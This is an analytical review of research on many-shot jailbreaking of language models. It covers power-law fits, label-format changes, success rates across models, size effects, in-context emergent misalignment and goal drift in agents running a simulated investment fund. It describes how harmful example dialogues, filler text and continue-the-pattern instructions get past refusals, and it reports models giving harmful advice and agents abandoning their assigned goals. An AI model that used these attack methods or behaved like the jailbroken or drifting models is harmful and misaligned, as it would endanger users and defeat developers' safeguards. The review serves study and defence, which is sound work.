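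The result fits a more abstract inference by the model, that the assistant in this conversation answers whatever people ask. If the model were only finding similar questions earlier in the prompt and imitating their answers, examples without any deception should have helped very little. Examples of discrimination alone fit the abstract inference, but they also fit a narrower one, that the assistant is prejudiced and otherwise well behaved. Varied examples rule out the narrower one. Similarly, a list that pairs countries with their capitals could be pairing them with their largest cities, until a line pairs Australia with Canberra.

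Under the persona theory of Marks and colleagues, this would happen because the examples bring out a character with few scruples. The experiment is compatible with that theory but doesn't test it, because a general rule such as "always comply" would produce the same answers.

Loose matching between the examples and the final request could also explain part of the effect. A prompt that draws on several categories is more likely to contain something close to the request, since fraud, for example, usually involves deception. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the diversity of the examples while keeping their similarity to the final request fixed. The loss of strength in most categories suggests that the model picks up something partly abstract and partly tied to the topic.

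Transfer matters for misuse because someone who wants help with a particular harm may have no examples of it. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough prompt might work on any topic. Their evidence covers only a few broad categories, and Claude 2.0 already had the knowledge to answer the questions in all of them.

### Changes of format

A developer might try to detect a many-shot prompt by looking for the user and assistant labels, which it repeats hundreds of times. The researchers therefore altered the labels in three ways, including translating them into another language, and measured the negative log-likelihood of insulting replies. The changes substantially shifted the curve's starting point (its intercept) but hardly affected how fast it fell with more shots (its exponent). If anything, the unusual formats made the attack more effective, possibly because the model's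 safety training had used only the standard one.

The model's activations suggest why the exponent stayed the same. The researchers found a direction that separates the two speakers by averaging the difference between the activations for the user's label and the assistant's across 1,000 ordinary conversations. When they replaced both labels with unrelated words, the activations for the new words lined up with that direction over the first few exchanges, which means the model had inferred from the conversation which word stood for which speaker. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, an order not seen in training. Once the model has identified the speakers, the remaining examples can probably affect it as they would in the standard format.

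### The power law

The rates in the table above seem to show a threshold, with almost nothing happening until 16 shots and then a rapid climb. The negative log-likelihood of harmful answers behaves more smoothly. Anil and colleagues found that it falls along a power law:

NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

- NLL is the average negative log-likelihood of the harmful responses.
- n is the number of shots.
- C is the intercept. It sets how high the curve starts, since with one shot the formula gives C + K.
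- α is the exponent. It sets how fast the curve falls as shots are added.
- K is the floor, the value that the curve approaches but never crosses, however many shots the prompt contains.

When K is zero, taking logarithms turns the formula into ln NLL = ln C − α ln n, which is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic axes. When K is above zero, the line levels off.

Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. The negative log-likelihood is then 8n^−0.5, or 8 divided by the square root of the number of shots. The table compares this model with one whose C is twice as large. Each probability is that of a single response with the given negative log-likelihood.

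| Shots | NLL if C = 8 | Probability | NLL if C = 16 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% | 2 | 14% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 37% |

The same smooth curve looks like a threshold when expressed as probabilities. Going from 1 shot to 4 makes the response more than 50 times as likely, but still too rare to show up clearly in a small sample.

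Doubling C quadruples the number of shots needed. The first model reaches a negative log-likelihood of 2 at 16 shots and the second at 64. For a value of 1, they need 64 and 256. The general formula for the shots needed to reach a given value is:

n = (C / (NLL − K))^(1/α)

Doubling C therefore multiplies the shots needed by 2^(1/α). This is 4 when α is 0.5, but 16 when α is 0.25.

A smaller exponent protects the model far more than a larger C does. If C stays at 8 and α drops from 0.5 to 0.25, reaching a negative log-likelihood of 1 takes 4,096 shots instead of 64. At an exponent of zero, extra shots would have no effect. Raising the floor, K, would also cap the probability of a harmful response, however long the prompt. With K at 3, for instance, the response could never become more likely than about 5%. Raising only C makes the attack longer and more expensive but still possible. Anil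 and colleagues therefore judged defences by whether they affected the exponent or the floor.

On Claude 2.0, the four categories of harmful request had similar exponents despite their very different content. This fits the success rates, which followed roughly the same curve for violent requests as for deceptive ones, although violent requests needed about three times as many shots.

The formula has a flaw at the low end, because it gives an infinite negative log-likelihood when there are no shots. Anil and colleagues also fitted a version that levels off at both ends:

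NLL = C · (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K

Here n₀ sets roughly how many shots it takes before the curve starts to fall steeply. This version described an older family of Anthropic models well even at small numbers of shots. However, it has one more adjustable number than the simple law, so it should fit somewhat better anyway.

### Harmless tasks follow the same curve

The power law also holds for harmless tasks such as trivia. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that harmful and harmless examples work through related mechanisms.

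A shared curve is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, though, because many unrelated processes produce power laws. A language model's pretraining error follows one as developers add data, and so does the error in an opinion poll, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people asked. Anil and colleagues derived the same power law from two different causes within one simplified model of in-context learning. Most of the experiments also covered only about 1 to 256 shots, a range so short that several other curves would look nearly straight on a log-log plot.

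Another weakness of the comparison is that the matching results come from two different versions of the model. The researchers measured most of the harmful tasks on Claude 2.0, but they measured the harmless ones on its pretrained base model, which had no safety training to overcome.

Ablations would provide stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar curves, which cannot establish one on their own. Harmful examples and harmless few-shot tasks would very likely share a mechanism if disabling the attention heads that a model needs for the harmless tasks also stopped the harmful examples from working, while disabling the same number of other heads did not.

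### Success rates on newer models

Two studies from 2026 give many-shot success rates for more recent models with no defence added beyond the developer's own. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested two small open models and two commercial ones. He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, used many-shot jailbreaking as a baseline for a different attack and ran it with 256 shots on 80 HarmBench requests. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests on which the attack succeeded:

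| Model | Chen and colleagues | He and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | – | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | – | 5 |

The attack still works on some capable models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, has the highest rate in the table. The result was similar on AdvBench, another public collection of requests, where the attack succeeded against this model 64% of the time according to one judge and 68% according to another. The rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 54% and 50%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max stayed at zero throughout.

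General ability does not explain this split, because models of broadly similar strength fall at both ends. The developers' safeguards are a more likely cause, but the rates alone don't show whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the prompt.

It is unclear how many shots Chen and colleagues used for their main figures. They label the main table a 32-shot test, but elsewhere they report that Llama peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots and that Qwen rose from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. The main figures therefore look like each model's peak. Llama's peak at 64 shots also shows that success does not always keep growing with prompt length, perhaps because a small model handles very long prompts less well. Two other models were much more resistant, but their rates still rose with longer prompts, reaching 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 at 256 shots.

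Comparisons between studies are unreliable. GPT-4o scored 10.2% in one and 0% in the other. The two studies used different automated judges on HarmBench, yet their HarmBench results for Qwen are fairly similar. On AdvBench, Qwen scored 43.5% in one and 10% in the other, even though both used the same judge, Llama Guard 3, so something else must explain that gap, such as the choice of examples. The rise in Claude's HarmBench rate from 31% to 71% is equally unreliable evidence that Claude has become more vulnerable since 2023, because the later test had twice as many shots, fewer requests and a different judge.

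An attack's measured success rate can change greatly with the choice of judge alone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight other attacks on three open models. Translating requests into less widely spoken languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword-matching judge, but only 2.7% according to a language model following a detailed scoring guide. The number of attempts also affects the result. When the researchers sent each request 100 times unchanged, half of the requests succeeded at least once, even according to the stricter judge.

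When none of 80 requests succeed, the true success rate could also still be as high as about 4%. Claude 2.0 had rates in that range at 8 shots, when its negative log-likelihood was already falling. Success counts therefore can't show whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a flat curve or only a very high intercept.

Longer prompts could help distinguish the two, but none of these studies used more than 256 shots. A million-token context window would hold nearly 3,000 examples of the average length given to Claude 2.0.

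Success rates for many-shot attacks on the most recent frontier models are hard to find. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers newer Claude models, but its main results concern other kinds of attack, such as persuasion and automated searches for a wording that works. Two kinds of attack were used on all three models in the study, and they succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Resistance to those attacks did not improve steadily with each release, so a many-shot result for one version may not hold for the next.

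## Are larger models more susceptible?

Larger models were more susceptible to many-shot jailbreaking in the best-known test, which Anthropic ran on its Claude 2.0 family. Results from other model families are mixed. In one, the largest model was much harder to jailbreak than the smaller ones. Differences in training often affect susceptibility more than size does.

The argument for a general trend has three premises:

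1. Larger models learn faster from the examples in a prompt.
2. They learn harmful examples in the same way as harmless ones.
3. Post-training doesn't make up the difference.

If all three are true, developers who keep scaling up their models without changing how they train them should expect the attack to need fewer and fewer shots.

### The Claude 2.0 experiment

Anil and colleagues attacked five model sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, labelled from "tiny" to "huge", and fitted a power law to each. The larger models needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful response. On many tasks they also had larger exponents, so each additional shot had more effect on them.

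This is the most direct evidence for the trend because it tests all three premises together. The examples were harmful, and every model had gone through reinforcement learning. But it covers only one model family from 2023, and it measures the negative log-likelihood of harmful responses, not how often the models gave them.

### A law in which size moves only the floor

An appendix to the same paper describes the effect of size differently. There, Anil and colleagues fitted one law to a whole family of older Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights:

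NLL = C · (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K(N)

N is the number of weights and n is the number of shots. This is the version of the power law that levels off at both ends, except that the floor, K, now depends on the model's size. The exponent, α, is the same for every model.

The joint law was a good fit for two harmless tasks, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), but it did not fit the questions about psychopathy. The evidence for a fixed exponent therefore comes from tasks that don't conflict with safety training, and it may not apply to harmful ones.

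The two descriptions predict different risks for a model ten times larger. The numbers below are invented and use the simple law for negative log-likelihood (NLL), NLL = C · n^(−α) + K, with C set to 8. The original model has an exponent α of 0.25 and a floor K of 1. The larger model's exponent rises to 0.375 in one forecast, and its floor drops to 0 in the other. Each cell gives the NLL, with the corresponding probability of a single response in brackets.

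| Shots | Original model | Ten times larger, higher exponent | Ten times larger, lower floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (0.01%) | 9 (0.01%) | 8 (0.03%) |
| 16 | 5 (0.7%) | 3.8 (2.2%) | 4 (1.8%) |
| 256 | 3 (5%) | 2 (14%) | 2 (14%) |
| 4,096 | 2 (14%) | 1.4 (26%) | 1 (37%) |

A test at 256 shots would not distinguish the two forecasts. At one shot, the model with the higher exponent looks as safe as the original, so a developer who tested only short prompts would miss the added danger. The model with the lower floor is nearly three times as likely as the original to give the harmful response at every prompt length, including one shot. Its risk also has no cap, whereas a floor of 1 keeps the probability below 37% however long the prompt is.

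The forecasts also diverge as models keep growing. Under the joint law, increasing model size would eventually stop having an effect because the floor can't fall below zero, whereas exponents could in principle keep rising.

Later work on joint laws has also used harmless tasks. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) modelled how the performance of 12 Llama 2 models depends on their training compute and the length of the context. Its tasks were arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. Most of the benefit came from the first few examples.

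### Do larger models follow their prompts more closely?

There is good evidence for the first premise on harmless tasks. Larger models are better at learning arbitrary labels and more likely to follow flipped ones. Among models with up to 7 billion parameters, larger ones also depend more on function-vector heads. But a prompt can influence a model in different ways, and these don't necessarily all increase with size.

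In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) placed a short text before a factual question and measured how much it raised the model's score for a wrong answer mentioned in the text. For example, the text before "The capital of Germany is" might be a false claim that the capital is Munich, or just the word "Calculator". They tested seven pretrained Cerebras-GPT models. From the smallest model (111 million weights) to the largest (13 billion), the boost from a false claim fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia family showed the same pattern.

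Larger models were less influenced by a false claim but more influenced by a meaningless word. It is unclear which of these a harmful example resembles more. Like the false claim, it conflicts with the model's training, but it conflicts with training to refuse rather than with factual knowledge. These pretrained models had no training to refuse, and they saw one short text instead of hundreds of examples.

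Training on long prompts may also make larger models more dependent on examples. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained models on synthetic tasks with varying numbers of examples in the prompt. On some tasks, training with more examples widened the gap between performance with supporting examples and performance with conflicting ones, and the gap widened more in larger models.

### Harmful examples or long prompts?

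Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested many-shot jailbreaking on several sizes of two open model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. They used 50 requests that models refused when given no examples. At 512 shots, the prompts filled about 128,000 tokens, the most that these models accept. The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer when the prompt opened with an ordinary, harmless instruction:

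| Model | 128 shots | 256 shots | 512 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 10 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6 | 4 | 78 |

The two families show opposite trends. The largest of these Qwen models was the most resistant, while only the largest of the Llama models gave harmful answers. An even smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, reached about 40% at around 32,000 tokens, where the three larger ones were at 2% or below.

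These results also count against the second premise. Nearly all of the change came when the prompt approached the models' maximum length, but if the models were gradually learning from harmful examples, their rates should have climbed well before 512 shots. Kim and colleagues then filled the same space with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, and success depended mainly on the length of the prompt, not the number of examples. Meaningless filler text also worked, and harmless questions and answers often worked as well as harmful ones, or better on the Llama models.

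A model can't learn to misbehave from filler text, so something else, such as a general loss of reliability in very long prompts, must be weakening its refusals. However, the prompts used to compare different content all opened with an instruction designed to make the model ignore its rules, and the filler may only have made that instruction more effective.

The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B fit the second premise better, because harmful examples led to more harmful answers than harmless examples did. Instruction tuning made the model less vulnerable to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Harmful and harmless examples may therefore work through the same mechanism in a pretrained model, while post-training adds a different weakness.

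Kim and colleagues also found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the negative log-likelihood of harmful responses fell steadily with more shots, but the success rate stayed near zero across most of the range. The model may have been approaching a threshold for complying with harmful requests that it never reached. Or it may only have become better at predicting the style and wording of the answers, without getting closer to complying. If the second explanation is right, Anthropic's comparison could overstate how much more dangerous the larger Claude models were.

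The choice of test can matter as much as size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues jailbroke the same Llama model 63.5% of the time with 64 shots. But Kim and colleagues used the harmless instruction and got no harmful answers from it at any length they tested, from 1 to 512 shots.

### Does post-training keep pace?

The third premise is partly about how much safety training a model gets. If larger models need more to reach the same level of resistance, a developer who uses the same amount at every size will leave the larger models more exposed.

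In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in toy models. They trained networks with 8 to 114 million weights on sequences from five artificial random processes, each standing for a task. They then fine-tuned the networks on only one of the five to suppress the others, and checked whether examples in the prompt could bring a suppressed task back.

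From these results they estimated each network's prior, the probability it assigned to each task before it was given any examples. With enough fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly towards the favoured task. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning data before this happened, but the amount needed to change what the networks had learned about each task was about the same at every size.

If real models behave the same way, safety training that is enough for a small model may leave a larger one with much of its original tendency to misbehave. But the largest of these networks was thousands of times smaller than a leading model, and developers can do more safety training on larger models. The finding may also depend on the training method, because a second method, which used pairs of preferred and rejected sequences, changed the networks' knowledge of the tasks as well as the prior. Arora and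 colleagues tested real models with up to 405 billion weights, but compared a model before and after instruction tuning at only one size, 8 billion.

Size looks more helpful when models are trained against attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Most were classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as spam and ordinary email. The attacks added a string of tokens chosen to make the models fail. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights did worse than one with 124 million.

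Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on examples of successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer of these examples to reach a given level of robustness, but their training used more computing power because each example took more to process. Larger models were also more robust when the attack string moved from the end of the text to slightly earlier, but no model size was reliably robust when it moved to the beginning.

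This seems to conflict with the toy-network results, where larger models needed more data. The difference is probably in the goal of the training. The classifiers learned to give correct answers despite an attack, and greater ability helps with that. The toy networks had to stop expecting tasks they had already learned well. Many-shot jailbreaking looks more like the toy networks' case, since it brings back behaviour the model learned in pretraining.

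### Size and other kinds of jailbreak

In studies of other attacks, larger models are often more resistant, at least after safety training. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent the same harmful requests to 12 models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. With the jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate in the Qwen2.5 family fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In the Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion.

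The larger models gave harmful answers to plain requests less often, but the jailbreak prompts still had a strong effect on them. The two Qwen models at the extremes gave harmful answers to 11.8% and 1.8% of plain requests. Across all 12 models, the jailbreak prompts multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 6 to 18, and the largest models were mostly within the same range as the small ones. The larger models' lower starting rate resembles a higher intercept in many-shot jailbreaking. Pal did not vary the number of shots, so the comparison is limited to the intercept.

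The type of attack also matters. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computing power it took to jailbreak three sizes of Qwen2.5 half of the time. Between the models with 0.5 and 7 billion weights, the computing power needed rose 20-fold for an attack that searches for an effective string of tokens, but only 2.8-fold for one that uses ready-made templates. Part of each increase occurs because every attempt involves running the model, and larger models take more computing power to run. Within ten attempts, the template attack still succeeded 94% of the time against the larger model, compared with 99% against the smaller one.

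Other studies have mixed results on whether larger models are more susceptible. In *JailBound* (2026), attack success peaked at intermediate sizes in three families, at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) reports that success rose with size in every family tested except Llama 3. This attack is closer to many-shot jailbreaking than most because it also manipulates the conversation that a model sees, so the finding gives some support to the trend in the Claude models.

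Leading models usually resist ordinary jailbreaks better than small open ones. In Pal's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 9.4% of requests, while most models with up to 7 billion weights did so more than half of the time. But some small models do well. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, gave harmful answers to 25.4% of requests, compared with 41.0% for Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models from 0 to 100 for robustness against three kinds of jailbreak. Claude 4.5 scored 98, GPT-5 scored 90 and Gemini 3 scored 70, while an open Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights scored 99.

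High scores of this kind don't reliably predict how well a model resists many-shot jailbreaking. The 256-shot attack by He and Li succeeded 71% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the Claude 4.5 model in the robustness ranking was among the best.

### What changes along with size

Models of different sizes usually differ in several other ways too, of which post-training is probably the most important. Ehghaghi and colleagues isolated its effect with Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, all with 8 billion weights. The template attack succeeded within ten attempts on every request to the pretrained version. After supervised fine-tuning, it succeeded on 50%. Training on human or machine preferences raised this to 67%, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 90%. With size held fixed, the later stages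 of training undid most of the protection from supervised fine-tuning.

Differences in how well models handle long prompts can distort comparisons between model sizes in either direction. A small model may look safe because it loses track of hundreds of examples that a larger model can still use. A small model may also look dangerous because its refusals break down near its maximum context length. In the Qwen results above, the smaller models' high rates at 512 shots could reflect this breakdown rather than faster learning.

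Susceptibility also depends on whether a model reasons before answering. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and on. Under attack, the model gave safe answers 75.6% of the time without reasoning and 52.0% with it. Pangu-Embedded-7B, a model of similar size, fell from 84.3% to 42.1% with reasoning on, although it was already less safe in that mode without an attack. Tests of commercial models don't always hold this setting fixed. In the first stage of testing for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 used medium reasoning while Claude Opus 4.8 used a much higher level.

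According to the same leaderboard, companies that host their own models usually add defences beyond the model's training, such as filters that check prompts or answers. Kim and colleagues left out most commercial models for this reason, but Google let them turn off the filters on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the filters off, the model answered 14% of the harmful requests with no examples, 46% with four and 31% with 512.

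## When do examples change a model's wider conduct or goals?

Eight examples of reckless advice can lead a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a controlled test, however, only a few models did this, mainly when the prompt presented the examples as behaviour to continue. Agents also copy misconduct they find in their context, sometimes from a single example. In most of these cases the agent seems to have continued a pattern or picked up a method, and there is little evidence that it adopted a new goal.

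### Four outcomes that need different evidence

Harmful examples can have at least four effects, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

| Outcome | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Answering a harmful request | The model refuses the request without the examples and answers it with them |
| Adopting a trait on a questionnaire | The answers fit the trait even when the wording and the order of the options change |
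| Answering unrelated questions harmfully | The model gives harmful answers on topics that the examples don't cover, and doesn't do so after harmless examples of the same length |
| Pursuing a different goal | The agent's actions serve the new goal even where repeating its earlier actions would not |

Most of the many-shot jailbreaking results concern harmful requests. They show that Claude 2.0 would give dangerous instructions when asked, but not how it would respond to a request for help with loneliness. The personality questionnaires are also weak evidence about wider conduct.

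A change of goal is the hardest to establish. Suppose an agent is told to maximise a fund's profit, but its context shows it buying shares in wind-power companies to cut emissions. If it keeps buying them, it may have adopted the goal of cutting emissions, or it may just be repeating its earlier purchases. A test could distinguish these by having one of the companies switch to coal. An agent that aimed to cut emissions would then sell its shares in that company, while an agent that repeated the pattern would buy more.

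### Harmful answers to unrelated questions

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow area to unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Afonin and colleagues found a similar spread without fine-tuning in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026), where narrow harmful examples in the prompt changed the answers to unrelated questions. They explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

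*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between examples, which show a model how to respond, and documents, which give it information to weigh. Earlier prompts had presented harmful answers as an assistant's replies and ended with a space for the next reply. Their effect could therefore have come from the harmful text itself or from the cue to continue it.

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight harmful answers in two forms. The answers contained either risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. One prompt presented them as an assistant's replies to users, as in ordinary few-shot prompting. The other presented them as excerpts from documents to consult and left out the users' questions.

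The model then answered 64 questions, including some about its wishes and about philosophy. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so the researchers also analysed a stricter set of 35 that had no connection with finance, danger, medicine, crime or vulnerable people. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

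| Harmful answers in the prompt | Questions | Shown as an assistant's replies | Shown as documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | All 64 | 30.6 | 0.6 |
| Financial advice | Strict 35 | 28.6 | 1.1 |
| Sports advice | All 64 | 32.3 | 0.8 |
| Sports advice | Strict 35 | 31.4 | 1.4 |

The gap was about as large on the strict questions, so the model was not just giving more bad advice about money or sport. One question described feeling isolated after a move abroad. After the assistant-style examples, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. After the documents, it reassured the person that such feelings are normal and suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

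The result held across different sets of examples and prompt layouts. Liu and colleagues drew ten sets of eight examples for each topic, and every set produced a gap, ranging from 11 to 44 percentage points. They also tried four prompt layouts on 35 new questions and found gaps of 51 to 68 points. These gaps are larger partly because the new questions came from a collection designed to bring out bad traits.

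People also checked the judge's verdicts on a sample of 320 answers without knowing which prompt had produced each answer. They found misalignment in 31.3% of the answers that followed financial examples and in none of those that followed financial documents. The judge's figures for the same answers were 27.5% and zero.

### What made the examples work

The two prompts differed in several ways at once, including layout and headings. Liu and colleagues therefore presented the same eight financial answers in a series of other forms:

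| Presentation of the harmful answers | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Documents to consult | 0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9 |
| Few-shot examples | 37.5 |
| The log, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 52.3 |
| The documents, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 68.0 |

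A question-and-answer layout alone had almost no effect. The rate of misaligned answers rose when the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue, either through the few-shot format or through an explicit instruction. The instruction alone was not enough. When the researchers replaced the harmful documents with sound advice of the same length, the model gave no misaligned answers. With the harmful documents, 54.3% of its answers to the strict questions were misaligned.

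The two highest rates in the table come from prompts with an instruction to continue a harmful pattern, which makes the harmful answers less surprising. The few-shot result is better evidence of spontaneous spread because that prompt contained no such instruction.

A short description of a character with bad values, without any examples, produced misaligned answers more often than examples did (68.8% versus 41.4% in the financial version of the experiment). This fits the persona theory, though a general rule to give reckless answers would produce the same result. The model gave advice but took no actions in these tests, so the results don't show whether it pursued any goal.

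### Examples in a real conversation

An agent's context contains its own earlier replies and the output of its tools, such as search results. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers in one or the other, using genuine conversation turns instead of a single long message. Without an instruction to continue, at most 4.8% of answers were misaligned. The table shows the rates with the instruction:

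| Model and topic | Assistant's earlier replies (%) | Tool output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 35.2 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 19.0 | 1.9 |

Gemini continued the pattern wherever it appeared, but Grok mostly ignored it in tool output. The difference for Grok is large but was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a second human check, one person reviewed 80 answers, chosen to include difficult cases. The reviewer confirmed all 14 that the judge had marked as misaligned and found 20 more. The judge had missed most of Gemini's misaligned answers, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the table.

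The rates without an instruction are surprisingly low, given that few-shot examples in a single message had produced rates of 53 to 68% on the same questions. Gemini may treat examples in one message as a pattern to complete, but its own earlier turns as a conversation it can still correct. If so, a few bad replies in an ordinary chat are less dangerous than the headline results suggest.

Liu and colleagues also tried a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which models should prioritize over a user's message. Gemini gave misaligned answers 40 to 56% of the time when messages pushed it to continue the harmful pattern. When the system prompt labelled the same material as untrusted evidence, Gemini gave no misaligned answers in 105 attempts for each topic and type of message. They used fixed messages, so an attacker who adapted to the system prompt might do better.

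In another experiment, a search system retrieved a mixture of harmful and sound documents. Instructing the model to continue their pattern raised the rate of unsafe answers from 1.0% to 18.8% for finance and from 2.6% to 54.5% for sports. The effect on unrelated questions was much weaker. With the financial documents, 4.5% of the coherent answers to these questions were misaligned, which was not significantly different from zero. Bad advice on the documents' topic is therefore poor evidence of broad misalignment.

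### Which models are affected?

Liu and colleagues found the gap in only some models. In Grok 4.1, it was 10.9 percentage points for financial examples and 12.5 for examples that stated false beliefs. In Kimi K2.5, it was 6.2 points for false beliefs and almost zero for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers. However, the researchers collected only 32 answers per condition from each of these models, so they could have missed a true rate of up to about 9%.

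The only systematic comparison of sizes used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. With eight examples, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2.7% of the time, and the documents had about as much effect as the examples. The largest model gave no misaligned answers even with 128 examples. These rates are too low to show whether susceptibility rises or falls with size. Many of these open models refused or became incoherent when the prompt was filled with reckless advice.

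With two to eight financial examples, about 40% of Gemini's coherent answers in one test were misaligned. The share fell to 27.4% with 16 examples and 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. Many-shot jailbreaking of Claude 2.0 showed the opposite trend. The Gemini test used only one set of examples, so the decline may reflect the particular examples added. Still, developers cannot assume that the longest prompts are the most likely to change a model's wider conduct.

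In-context emergent misalignment may also differ from the version caused by fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on narrow harmful data did the most damage on questions that the original model represented similarly to the training data. Prompting a model to play a bad character instead caused harm that showed no such trend. Applying the same measure to few-shot examples would help show whether they act more like weak fine-tuning or more like a request to play a character.

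The format of the material matters in both cases. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Such changes in format reduced the rate of misalignment after fine-tuning by an average of 52.5%.

### Agents that drift from their goals

Experiments with agents come closer to testing goals, because an agent's actions can serve one goal at the expense of another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, where pursuing profit and keeping emissions low meant buying different shares. In one test, the agent's lasting goal was to cut emissions, but it had instructions to make money first, until it reached a set target. It then had to return to cutting emissions, with up to 64 rounds of its own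 profit-seeking trades in its context.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept almost perfectly to its goal after 64 rounds, which took more than 90,000 tokens. Agents drifted mostly through inaction, failing to sell the old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- They replaced the trading history with one repeated token, at the same total length. Almost every drift score was much lower than before, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause.
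- They kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own past replies with random strings. Drift scores rose as the number of meaningless replies grew, and the agents that had drifted most before tended to do worst here too.

An agent that imitates random strings is only continuing a pattern, because the strings don't express a goal. This supports pattern-matching as a cause of the original drift, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

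They also asked each agent to state its goal at the end. GPT-4o mini stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Such an answer may mean that the agent had adopted a new goal, or the agent may have been describing the pattern in its trading history, which was still in its context when it answered.

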